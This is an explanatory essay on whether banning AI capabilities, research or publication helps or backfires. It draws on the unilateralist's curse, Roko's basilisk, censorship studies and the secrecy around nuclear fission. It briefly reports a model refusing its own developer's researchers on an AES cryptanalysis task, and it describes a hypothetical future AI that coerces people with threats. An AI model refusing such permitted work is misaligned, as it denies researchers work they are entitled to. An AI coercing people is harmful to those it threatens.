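# Putting AI Capabilities and Research Questions Off-Limits: The Arguments For and Against, and Whether Prohibition Backfires

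## Kinds of restriction and the arguments on both sides

Governments, companies and researchers sometimes put a part of artificial intelligence (AI) off-limits by banning people from building it, studying it, publishing it, teaching it to a model or using it, or by requiring permission first. The practice is older than AI. States have classified nuclear physics, controlled exports of encryption software and stopped funding certain virus experiments, and people debating AI restrictions today reuse many of the arguments from those disputes.

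Supporters of such limits argue that nobody can undo certain harms once the means of causing them have spread. Critics argue that a ban draws attention to what it is meant to hide, pushes the work somewhere worse, and deprives the people who would have built defences of what they need to do so. These are claims about what happens after a ban, so past bans are evidence for judging them. But there are many kinds of ban, and a finding about one kind may not apply to another.

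### What a restriction covers and who imposes it

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues AI rules outside the United States and China, with examples of the two most common kinds of restriction. A ban on a *use* forbids one application of a technology but leaves the technology itself alone. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, restricts scraping facial images and using biometric data to infer people's political opinions. A ban on a *capability* requires that an AI system be unable to do something, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The Australian state of New South Wales, for example, sets limits on self-replication in its framework for assessing government AI. Campaigners want a capability ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive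 tasks.

A ban on a line of research applies earlier still, because it forbids investigating the question at all. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. A ban on publication allows the research but keeps the results private. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the two companies will not publish the methods their unreleased models used to find weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

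Machine learning adds two targets that the older disputes did not have. A developer can filter the training data, removing texts or genetic sequences on a subject before training so that the model never learns them; a maker of biological models might leave out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Or the developer can train the model to refuse. Then the knowledge stays inside the model and only the answers stop. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at first refused when researchers gave it a task on AES, a widely used cipher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. (The choice between filtering and refusal matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People who hold the parameters can train a refusal away. Putting back knowledge that was never there takes more work.)

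Restrictions also differ in who imposes them. Researchers can bind themselves, though in AI they have mostly signed statements asking others to set the limits. A company can restrict its own product. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to offer the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model only to trusted testers at first. This is vetted access, in which only users whose identity and purpose someone has checked get the restricted capability. Funders and buyers can attach conditions to their money. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires testing, but it binds only the firms that sell to the state. A state can legislate, as the EU did. States can also sign a treaty together, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal of September 2025, asked them to do so by the end of 2026. A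 treaty reaches much further than a company's policy, but it takes longer and many more parties can block it.

Bans also differ in firmness. A moratorium, or pause, is meant to last until a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A red line is meant to hold however large the expected benefit of crossing it. Many rules fall between the two, forbidding something unless the actor meets some requirement.

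Schwab and colleagues found 127 AI prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability, and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result however it comes about. They point out that a developer or regulator can test for a capability before release, but can act against a use or an outcome only after somebody has misbehaved or come to harm. People worried about irreversible harm therefore have reason to want limits on capabilities, research or data, but legislatures have mostly restricted uses or outcomes. Capability bans are also harder to write. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a level of capability at which it takes effect, and 56% include nothing about who would detect a breach.

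### The argument for boundaries

Regulators can usually correct their mistakes, for example by withdrawing a bad product they approved. But nobody can withdraw a published recipe or a model that ten thousand people have downloaded. When the facts are unclear, this is a reason to wait before releasing either one, since a ban that turns out to be foolish can be lifted next year. A common example of an irreversible mistake is the release of rabbits in Australia. The grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly expecting that they would do little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

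Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that societies prepare badly for rare disasters because they seldom happen and memories fade. His example is research on making flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal review, reviewers with much the same priorities as their own, and appeals to the general value of knowledge. These methods work tolerably for ordinary research problems, but there is no particular reason to think they work for a small chance of an enormous accident.

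Second, attack may be easier than defence, because an attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to close all of them on every machine. Repair is slow even for the two AI companies that found the weaknesses. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that they are hurrying to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems and expect to finish in the first half of 2027, with the critical parts done sooner. A hospital will take longer. More than a hundred companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare, because AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and easier to obtain, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

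This argument is weaker in some fields than in others, though. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the same letter as crediting AI with giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had piled up for years. Vaccines take longer to distribute than software patches, which engineers can copy to a million machines overnight.

Knowledge itself can also be dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a competent reader can work out alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An *attention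 hazard* arises when someone points to facts that were already public. A would-be attacker has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and a well-argued warning shortens that search.

This distinction matters when designing a ban because withholding the details works well against a data hazard but poorly against an idea hazard, where the idea is already public.

Bostrom also gives a reason for a leading country to slow its own research. Suppose it is far ahead in weapons but can keep its secrets for only about one generation of technology. Faster research will not lengthen its lead, because older secrets leak as fast as it makes new ones. It only gives everyone more destructive weapons sooner. A similar worry lay behind the codebreaking pause. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Still, Bostrom thought the best response to dangerous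 knowledge is often to do nothing rather than suppress it. Where something is needed, it may be enough to invest less in a field, or even to publish more, if the danger comes from people having only part of the information.

The remaining argument is that the risk of a dangerous release grows with the number of labs capable of one. Suppose ten labs each work out, independently, how to make something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it and releasing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. With twenty labs it is about 64%. To bring the joint risk for ten labs back down to 5%, the level for a single lab, each would have to cut its own chance to about 0.5%.

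Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. When many parties can each act alone, the one that most underrates the danger decides for all. In their model an initiative has a true value V\*, which nobody knows. Each of N agents sees V\* plus a random error, and acts if the result looks positive. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the error. If the initiative is in fact harmful (V\* below zero), a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and at least one of the N does so with probability

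P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an initiative is worth −1 and agents' errors in estimating its value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will wrongly judge it beneficial about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about half.

All the agents in this model want the common good, and their errors average out at zero. But the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which gets worse as the group grows. The group's average estimate would be quite a good guide, and it would improve with more members.

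The calculation assumes that labs make mistakes independently. Labs that hire from the same universities and run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their mistakes were identical, ten labs would be no more dangerous than one. If the other assumptions hold, the figure for a real industry is presumably between 5% and 40%, but nobody has measured it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The parties can pool their evidence, though this is a problem when the evidence is itself the hazard. Each party can also set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent would act on any estimate of a project's value above zero, but an agent should require an estimate above 0.54 if two agents could act, and above 1 if four could. Or each party can defer to the group, through a vote or an existing law. A binding ban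 is the bluntest form of deference because it makes one decision for everybody. When any single party can block a project, the opposite problem arises and too few good projects go ahead. A treaty that every state must ratify faces this problem.

The main doubt about the argument is historical, and the paper raises it in its discussion section. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries wanted them stopped, and it is not clear that a rule of deference would have done more good than harm. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply to this doubt that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier scholars were perhaps so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good.

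Armstrong's answer, which seems more useful, is to ask whether anything would catch the mistake later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials exist to catch them. The curse applies in full where no such check exists. Armstrong lists rare catastrophes, under-regulated areas and new technologies as such cases, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three.

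### The argument against, as five predictions

People usually sum up the case against bans with the slogan "prohibition backfires," which combines at least five separate claims. One of them could be true of a given ban while another is false.

1. Forbidding a thing raises interest in it. Psychologists use the word reactance for the urge to do or know something because someone has forbidden it. The Streisand effect is the public version, in which an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it, and experimenters have since tested the effect of censorship on curiosity. If the claim holds for AI, more people should be looking for the forbidden thing after the ban than before. That may not matter much, however. A million curious readers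 are harmless if none of them can build anything.

2. Outsiders learn from the ban where to look. This prediction concerns the few who *can* build something. A rival who notices that an enemy is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it, and by the same logic a list of forbidden capabilities doubles as a list of promising ones. The sign to look for is a competent rival who had ignored a subject and took it up once it became secret. Where everyone already knows that a technology is powerful, a ban gives little away.

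3. The work moves out of sight or abroad. This is displacement: the activity carries on with other people, places or tools. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country's borders or inside a handful of AI labs. (She is a Turing Award winner and also a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.) Anthropic and OpenAI likewise note that American labs are not the only ones. How far the prediction holds should depend on what the work requires. A mathematician can carry a proof across a border, and nobody carries a uranium enrichment plant.

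4. Only the careful comply. The people who heed a ban may be largely the people who would have taken precautions anyway. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies asked to pause their codebreaking research had done so, and that was a request to a few large American firms that the government knew by name. Here the two sides start from the same premise. Both think that the least cautious actor settles the outcome. Supporters conclude that this actor needs a binding rule, and critics doubt that the rule will bind.

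5. Defenders lose knowledge they need. Much of the work at issue is dual-use research, whose results can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Cryptographers come to trust a system because capable people have tried to break it and failed. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme for the age of quantum computers, had survived more than two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in 60 hours. No production system was affected, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains. Under a strict ban on attack research the weakness would have stayed there for someone else to find, possibly after people had come to rely on the scheme. And the model that refused the AES task was refusing its own maker's researchers.

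The fifth prediction weighs much more heavily against limits on research, which leave no defenders informed, than against limits on publication, which leave at least some informed. Goldwasser objects to slowing discovery, but she accepts delay in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, and she welcomes coordination with security agencies.

### A break-even sum

A small formula shows how these claims fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

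Set the harm that would occur without a ban at 100. Let *c* be the share of the activity that stops because people comply. Let *m* be how many times more dangerous the remainder becomes, unit for unit, than the activity was on average before. Let *D* be the extra harm that gets through because the ban also stopped some defensive work. Harm with the ban is then

100(1 − c)m + D.

If the result is below 100 the ban helps. If it is above 100 the ban backfires.

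| c | m | D | Harm with the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 30 | 70 | helps |
| 0.8 | 4 | 30 | 110 | backfires |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 80 | helps |
| 0.95 | 4 | 30 | 50 | helps |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 110 | backfires |

If four-fifths of people comply and the ban reduces defence by 30 points, the break-even point is m = 3.5. So a ban that most people obey can still leave the world worse off. Raising compliance to 95% would halve the harm.

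The term *m* can rise because the people who ignore a ban were already more dangerous than average, or because the ban makes the remaining work more dangerous. Suppose that the four-fifths who comply were the careful ones and had been causing only 20 of the 100 points of harm. The remaining fifth then causes 80, which makes *m* equal to 4, even though nobody has become more dangerous. Sorting of this kind can never push the first term above 100, because part of a group cannot cause more harm than the whole group did. The fourth prediction, taken alone, therefore describes a ban that achieves little, rather than one that backfires. For a ban to backfire, newcomers must arrive out of curiosity, rivals must take the ban as a hint, the work must move to a worse-run laboratory, or the defenders must fall behind.

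A restriction backfires, in the sense used here, when it leaves more of the harm it targeted than there would have been without it. Other losses don't count as backfire. If a limit on virology answers from AI models delays an unrelated cancer drug, the loss may be large, but it isn't part of *D*, which counts only weaker defence against the targeted harm. Some of the oldest complaints about secrecy also fall outside this definition. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose main source of power is access to secrets. Bostrom also describes a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions erode the habit of telling the truth. Any of these could be a good reason to reject a ban, even one that reduces the harm it targets.

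The severity of the feared disaster hardly affects whether a ban backfires. *D* is lost defence against the same disaster, so if the disaster is twice as bad, both sides of the comparison double and the break-even point stays the same. Severity does affect how much is worth giving up for a ban that helps. Two people can agree on how terrible an engineered pandemic would be and still disagree about a ban because they differ on whether the laboratories are few and visible or many and hidden (*c*), what the holdouts would do next (*m*), or how much a vaccine designer needs to know about the attack (*D*).

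The formula leaves out time, so it understates the case for moratoria. A pause may only postpone the harm, but *D* can fall below zero if defenders use the delay to replace old cryptography or stock a vaccine. If everyone simply waits, the pause doesn't have this effect.

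## A banned thought experiment and the studies of censorship and curiosity

A famous example of the claim that forbidding something makes people want it comes from AI. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument about a future AI to LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blog's founder, deleted the post within four hours and banned the subject for about five years. Many people who have never visited LessWrong now know the argument.

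### Roko's basilisk

Suppose that people one day build a benevolent superintelligence. About 150,000 people die every day, so each day of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Roko suggested that such an AI might therefore have a reason to frighten people in our time into building it sooner. It could do so by punishing those who had known what was at stake and had not given all they could, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. People who had never considered the matter would be safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who has not thought of it. Reading the argument would then put the reader at risk, which is why it is called a "basilisk", the name David Langford had used in a 1988 story for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

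Roko's argument relies on a threat that works backwards in time. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains it with two characters, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that somebody will write later. If Alice knows Bob's source code, and the code makes Bob punish anyone who left him no money, she has a reason to leave him money although he doesn't exist yet. If Bob reasoned only about causes and effects, he wouldn't punish her, because punishment couldn't change whether she had left the money, and Alice could see that in the code too. So the argument works only if Bob takes into account that Alice's prediction depends on how he decides. Yudkowsky himself had proposed a theory of decision-making along these lines, and Roko borrowed it.

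Most LessWrong users rejected the argument, and with good reason. Alice needs very detailed knowledge of Bob, and Yudkowsky later wrote that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. An AI that wanted to frighten people would also do best to let them believe the threat and then save itself the expense of carrying it out. And someone who firmly ignores all such threats gives nobody a reason to make them. (Roko was not collecting donations, as many later accounts had it. He thought the argument counted against building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind.)

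Yudkowsky answered in the discussion thread, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and gave two reasons for removing the post. The first was that it could give people nightmares, and Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, LessWrong's parent organisation, already had them. The second was that if some version of the argument did work, thinking about such an AI in detail would give it a motive. RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, preserves the deletion notice on its page *Roko's basilisk*. In the notice, Yudkowsky wrote that the distress to readers justified the removal even if everything else in the argument was false.

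He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version but feared that a clever reader might repair it. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading it, so he thought even a small chance of harm was enough to justify the ban. This is the usual argument for caution about irreversible harm.

The idea spread despite the ban. A few months later, an anonymous RationalWiki editor added a mocking paragraph about it to the site's article on LessWrong, and the paragraph grew into its own article. Because LessWrong's users could not discuss the subject on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's AI project, and they assumed that LessWrong's users believed the argument because Yudkowsky had banned it. Other outlets repeated these mistakes. In 2014, the web comic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate*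 ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. In *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, one reader remarked that Yudkowsky could hardly complain if people learned the story from RationalWiki after he had censored it for years.

The ban also served the people it was meant to protect poorly. The moderators had deleted the rebuttals along with the argument, and RationalWiki's editors say that worried LessWrong readers began emailing them for help because they had nowhere else to ask. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's present and former readers, 142 of 1,606 respondents (about 9%) said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 189 said they had, but only because they worry about everything. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the true share may well be lower. The ban also antagonized at least one user, who claimed in *How to lose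 100 karma in 6 hours* to have responded to a deletion by deliberately raising the risk of a worldwide catastrophe by an estimated 0.0001%.

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015. By then Yudkowsky had written on Reddit that he "very foolishly" yelled at Roko before deleting the post, and that he should have made it clear he did not think Roko was right. RationalWiki also quotes him as calling the removal "a huge mistake". But he still thought it was rotten of Roko to promptly put on the public internet an idea that Roko believed would get people tortured. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, the post that announced the end of the ban, argues that Yudkowsky was wrong either way, since a public scolding was a bad way to handle an argument that someone could plausibly have repaired, and there was no point in keeping up the ban if nobody could.

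The ban probably backfired by causing more nightmares than it prevented. LessWrong users quite often posted strange extrapolations of the site's ideas, and readers usually voted them down and forgot them. The same would most likely have happened to Roko's post had Yudkowsky left it alone. There was almost certainly no blackmail to prevent. It is hard to say which of Yudkowsky's actions made the ban backfire, because he insulted a well-known user in capital letters, deleted a discussion that people had already read, and then forbade all mention of it. A moderator who had quietly taken the post down and sent Roko a polite note might have avoided the backlash.

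### What a famous failure can prove

The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand. In 2003 she sued a photographer for $50 million over an aerial picture of her house, one of about 12,000 photographs in a public record of coastal erosion. Hardly anyone had looked at the picture before the lawsuit, but hundreds of thousands of people did afterwards. Another example people often give is the US government's attempt in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

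All these are cases of suppression that failed. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, so perhaps it works 99% of the time. If moderators and officials suppress 1,000 items, and 990 vanish while ten become famous, somebody who gathers examples from the news will find only the ten failures and may conclude that suppression always fails. The commenter's own example, a program that removed every post about Tesla from Reddit's technology forum, ran for over a year before anyone noticed, and the public knows about it only because someone eventually did.

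Alignment Forum is also cautious about the basilisk, treating it as an isolated and unusual incident. To learn how often bans raise interest, researchers have to start from a list of bans, or impose some themselves, and then record the effect of each one, including those that had none.

### Forbidden records, speeches and books

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that reactance arises when people lose a freedom they believed they had. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked students to rate music records and promised that they could choose one to keep. When the students learned that one of the records was no longer available, they tended to rate it higher than before. The psychologists Worchel and Arnold applied the idea to censorship in 1973. They told students that they would hear a speech, then told some of them that a censor had stopped it. Those students became keener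 to hear the speech and tended to move towards the speaker's opinion without having heard it.

Experiments of this kind are good at isolating a cause because students are randomly assigned to face the ban or not. But they record what students say they want soon afterwards, and saying so takes less motivation than walking to a library to get it.

In *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) studied monthly loans recorded by a large library supplier in 38 American states. The data run from January 2021 to June 2022, a period in which school districts and public libraries banned 468 of the titles in the sample. In their main analysis, they compared the 25 most frequently banned titles with 349 books on other subjects that had similar circulation, and measured how loans of each group changed around a book's first ban. In the raw figures, loans rose by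 14.9% for the banned books and 0.8% for the others. After the researchers adjusted for title, state and month, loans of the banned books rose by about 12% over the six months following the ban.

Borrowing of the banned books rose by 11% even in states where no library had banned anything. In Seattle, where the researchers could see borrowers' ages, children borrowed them about 19% more, and the increase came from children who had not recently borrowed books about race or gender. The bans therefore seem to have led new readers to these books, including children, whom the campaigners most wanted to keep away from them.

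For the other 443 banned titles, the effect was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Four-fifths of all the titles were only ever removed in batches of eight or more, when no single book got much attention. Even among the top 25, loans rose by roughly a quarter for titles that were widely seen on Twitter and barely changed for the rest. Discussion on Twitter increased after the bans and not before, so the books probably weren't banned because they were already becoming popular.

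The selection problem appears again in this study. A newspaper reader in 2022 would probably have heard of a few of the 25 books and almost none of the 443, and would have concluded that bans increase book sales.

The bans were also very easy to get around, since a book removed from one school was still on sale elsewhere. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that their results don't show what a national ban would do. They also couldn't see loans at individual libraries, so borrowing may have fallen in the districts that removed the books.

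### Old and new blocks in China

Getting past China's internet filter, known as the Great Firewall, takes a little effort. The usual method is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when someone removes that effort.

The researchers recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some 330 already used tools for getting around censorship, and the rest were assigned to groups at random. One group of 313 got 18 months of free access to a fast VPN that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Nearly half of the students given free access never used it. Of those who did, almost none spent time on the blocked foreign news sites. Fear does not seem to explain this, because the students knew that the service logged their visits, and most of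 those who used it still looked at pornography at least once.

Another 650 students got the VPN and four months of encouragement to use it. Chen and Yang first sent them newsletters about foreign news sites, then gave them four quizzes, each with a $2.50 reward for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and by the end about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. They had also become more sceptical of the government. Apparently they had not known how much they would value uncensored news. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long thought of censorship as a matter of supply, but that demand needs just as much attention.

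The news did not spread far beyond them. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, this effect was too small for the information to spread through the student body by itself, even if many more students had free access.

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist whose work Chen and Yang draw on, argues more generally that censorship can work even when people can get around it. In her account, a slow connection or a small fee deters most people because they aren't looking very hard, and they are unlikely to resent an obstacle that they take for a technical fault. Rough estimates for 2014 fit this account. The share of internet users who tweeted each day was about 65 times as high in Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, as in mainland China, although VPNs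 were cheap and some were free. Popular Chinese alternatives to Twitter must explain some of that gap, however.

A new block on something popular had quite different effects. On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Roberts and her colleague William Hobbs collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China from the weeks before and after. The block cut the number of people posting each day in their sample by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376, and brought no rush of curious newcomers to the site.

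But the other half carried on, which required a VPN. One VPN app went from 1,229th place among iPhone downloads in China to sixth overnight. The new VPN users could also reach everything else the firewall blocked. Sign-ups to Twitter from the mainland rose by more than 600% that day, mostly by people who had come for entertainment. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages got about 160,000 extra views, and interest grew in pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown as well as the Hong Kong protests. Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*. People learn to evade censorship to keep something they are used to, and then come across things they weren't looking for. Unlike the Streisand effect, this doesn't depend on curiosity about the banned thing.

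Twitter use in Hong Kong showed no similar jump, which suggests that the protests did not cause the surge. The data are a weakness, because few users tag their location and those who do may be unusual. Some of the effect lasted. Among people tweeting about the dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an ordinary week. But sign-ups in the week after the block had been about six times the normal rate, so those newcomers were only about half as likely as other users to tweet about him.

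Whether the Instagram block backfired depends on what the officials wanted. It may have helped keep pictures of tear gas off Chinese phones that week, but it also led more people to read about Tiananmen. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly where a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute, and evading the block carries little risk of punishment. By contrast, China had slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014, which gave users time to leave.

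Demand for censored material can also rise without any new ban. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the epidemic led people to bypass the firewall for news, and that they then also came across politically sensitive material unrelated to the disease.

These results fit together fairly well if the effect of a ban depends on whether people already wanted the material and whether they noticed the ban. Instagram's users had a daily habit and lost access overnight. Few borrowers had been looking for the 25 library books, but they learned of them through the publicity. Most of the Beijing students had no habit of reading foreign news and nobody drawing their attention to it, so a minor, long-standing obstacle was enough to keep them away. An episode from the same experiment supports this reading. When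 the firewall blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, the students who noticed spent more time on it than before, though they may have been more interested to begin with. The basilisk resembles the library books, because few people wanted it until Yudkowsky's public outburst.

If the only aim is to limit the number of readers, a quiet restriction should work better than a publicized one. For AI, this favours filtering a model's training data over teaching it to refuse, since users who get a refusal learn that something is being withheld. This is awkward for anyone who also wants restrictions to be open to challenge, because people cannot object to a rule they don't know about.

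### From readers to researchers and attackers

All of these studies count ordinary people. That is the right measure for books or news, because the censor wants to stop people reading. The number of curious readers matters much less for a dangerous capability, and a 12% rise might add almost nothing to the danger.

Small obstacles also tend to stop the people who are least determined to get past them. The users who stayed on Instagram after the block were those who had been getting the most likes and comments, and so had the most to lose. Someone set on causing harm presumably wants the forbidden thing much more than those users wanted Instagram. An obstacle that stops 95% of people may therefore prevent much less than 95% of the harm.

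Determined attackers may still lack skill. One commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argued that tedium is the main thing protecting the world from homemade nerve gas, because the chemistry is in textbooks but takes years to understand, and hardly anyone who gets that far wants to kill people. This is only an opinion, but it suggests that friction could matter most against attackers who are willing but not very able. They may give up or make a mistake at any of the many obstacles they face.

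A scientist whose field is suddenly closed is rather like an Instagram user in 2014, with an established habit, no good substitute and colleagues abroad who can help. Unlike the Beijing students, scientists already know how valuable the forbidden material is. But their employers and funders can punish them, and Hobbs and Roberts expect evasion to shrink as punishment becomes more likely. A ban that threatens scientists' salaries may therefore hold even if a ban on a website would not.

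None of these studies could have detected the rare expert who takes up a subject *because* it is banned. One such person among a million readers would not noticeably change any average, but might matter more than all the others combined. Such people can only be found in the histories of particular fields, where their names are sometimes recorded.

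## Secrecy about nuclear fission and the hydrogen bomb, 1939 to 1979

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he concluded that the West was working on a bomb. American physicists had agreed among themselves to withhold the papers, after a campaign that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began in 1939. A survey of ordinary readers would not pick up the reaction of a rare expert like Flerov.

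### Szilard's campaign

Szilard had worried since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom, releasing more neutrons that break up more atoms. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

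In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down a remote possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, and said he might soon send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

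The same month, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard's friends drew up a proper plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted the majority's wish. The plan also won support from two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American journal. Niels Bohr went along too, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

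Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he feared that if others published first he would lose funding for his nuclear power research. He had heard of the plan only from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to it. He also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken American press release had led him to think the secret was already out.

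On April 22 his team published an estimate that each split atom releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German scientists sent two separate letters to their government, and George Thomson warned the British one. Both countries then started official research programmes.

This failure is better evidence for secrecy than most of secrecy's successes. Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the experiment at the time, so two laboratories could have kept the result secret. Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to prevent this, as the unilateralist's curse predicts, although he refused mainly because he distrusted the other laboratories. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

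Still, silence would probably have gained months rather than years. It was already "common knowledge" in 1939 that a tremendously destructive bomb had come closer, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery.

### The American journals in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee to act. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves, and the government did nothing.

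Having already held back his own paper on reactors, Szilard tried to stop the publication of two more results. The first was a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showing that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs few neutrons. This mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, but agreed when a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to. The second was a prediction by Louis Turner at Princeton that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication by implying that an official secrecy scheme was under way.

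There was no such scheme yet. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and proposed prepublication review, meaning that a committee of physicists would read every paper on fission before it appeared. The committee printed the harmless papers and passed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised the authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. (Letters from the 1940s that APS News (2024) describes show three leading physicists debating when to release the withheld work at last.)

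Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed mainly because France was falling to the German army and few American physicists still needed persuading. He also asked less of them, because they kept the credit for their discoveries. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, which also helped.

### What the Germans missed

Weart suggests that keeping Fermi's graphite result secret might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough. According to this argument, they would have known that Bothe was wrong if they had read Fermi's result. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, gives much the same account.

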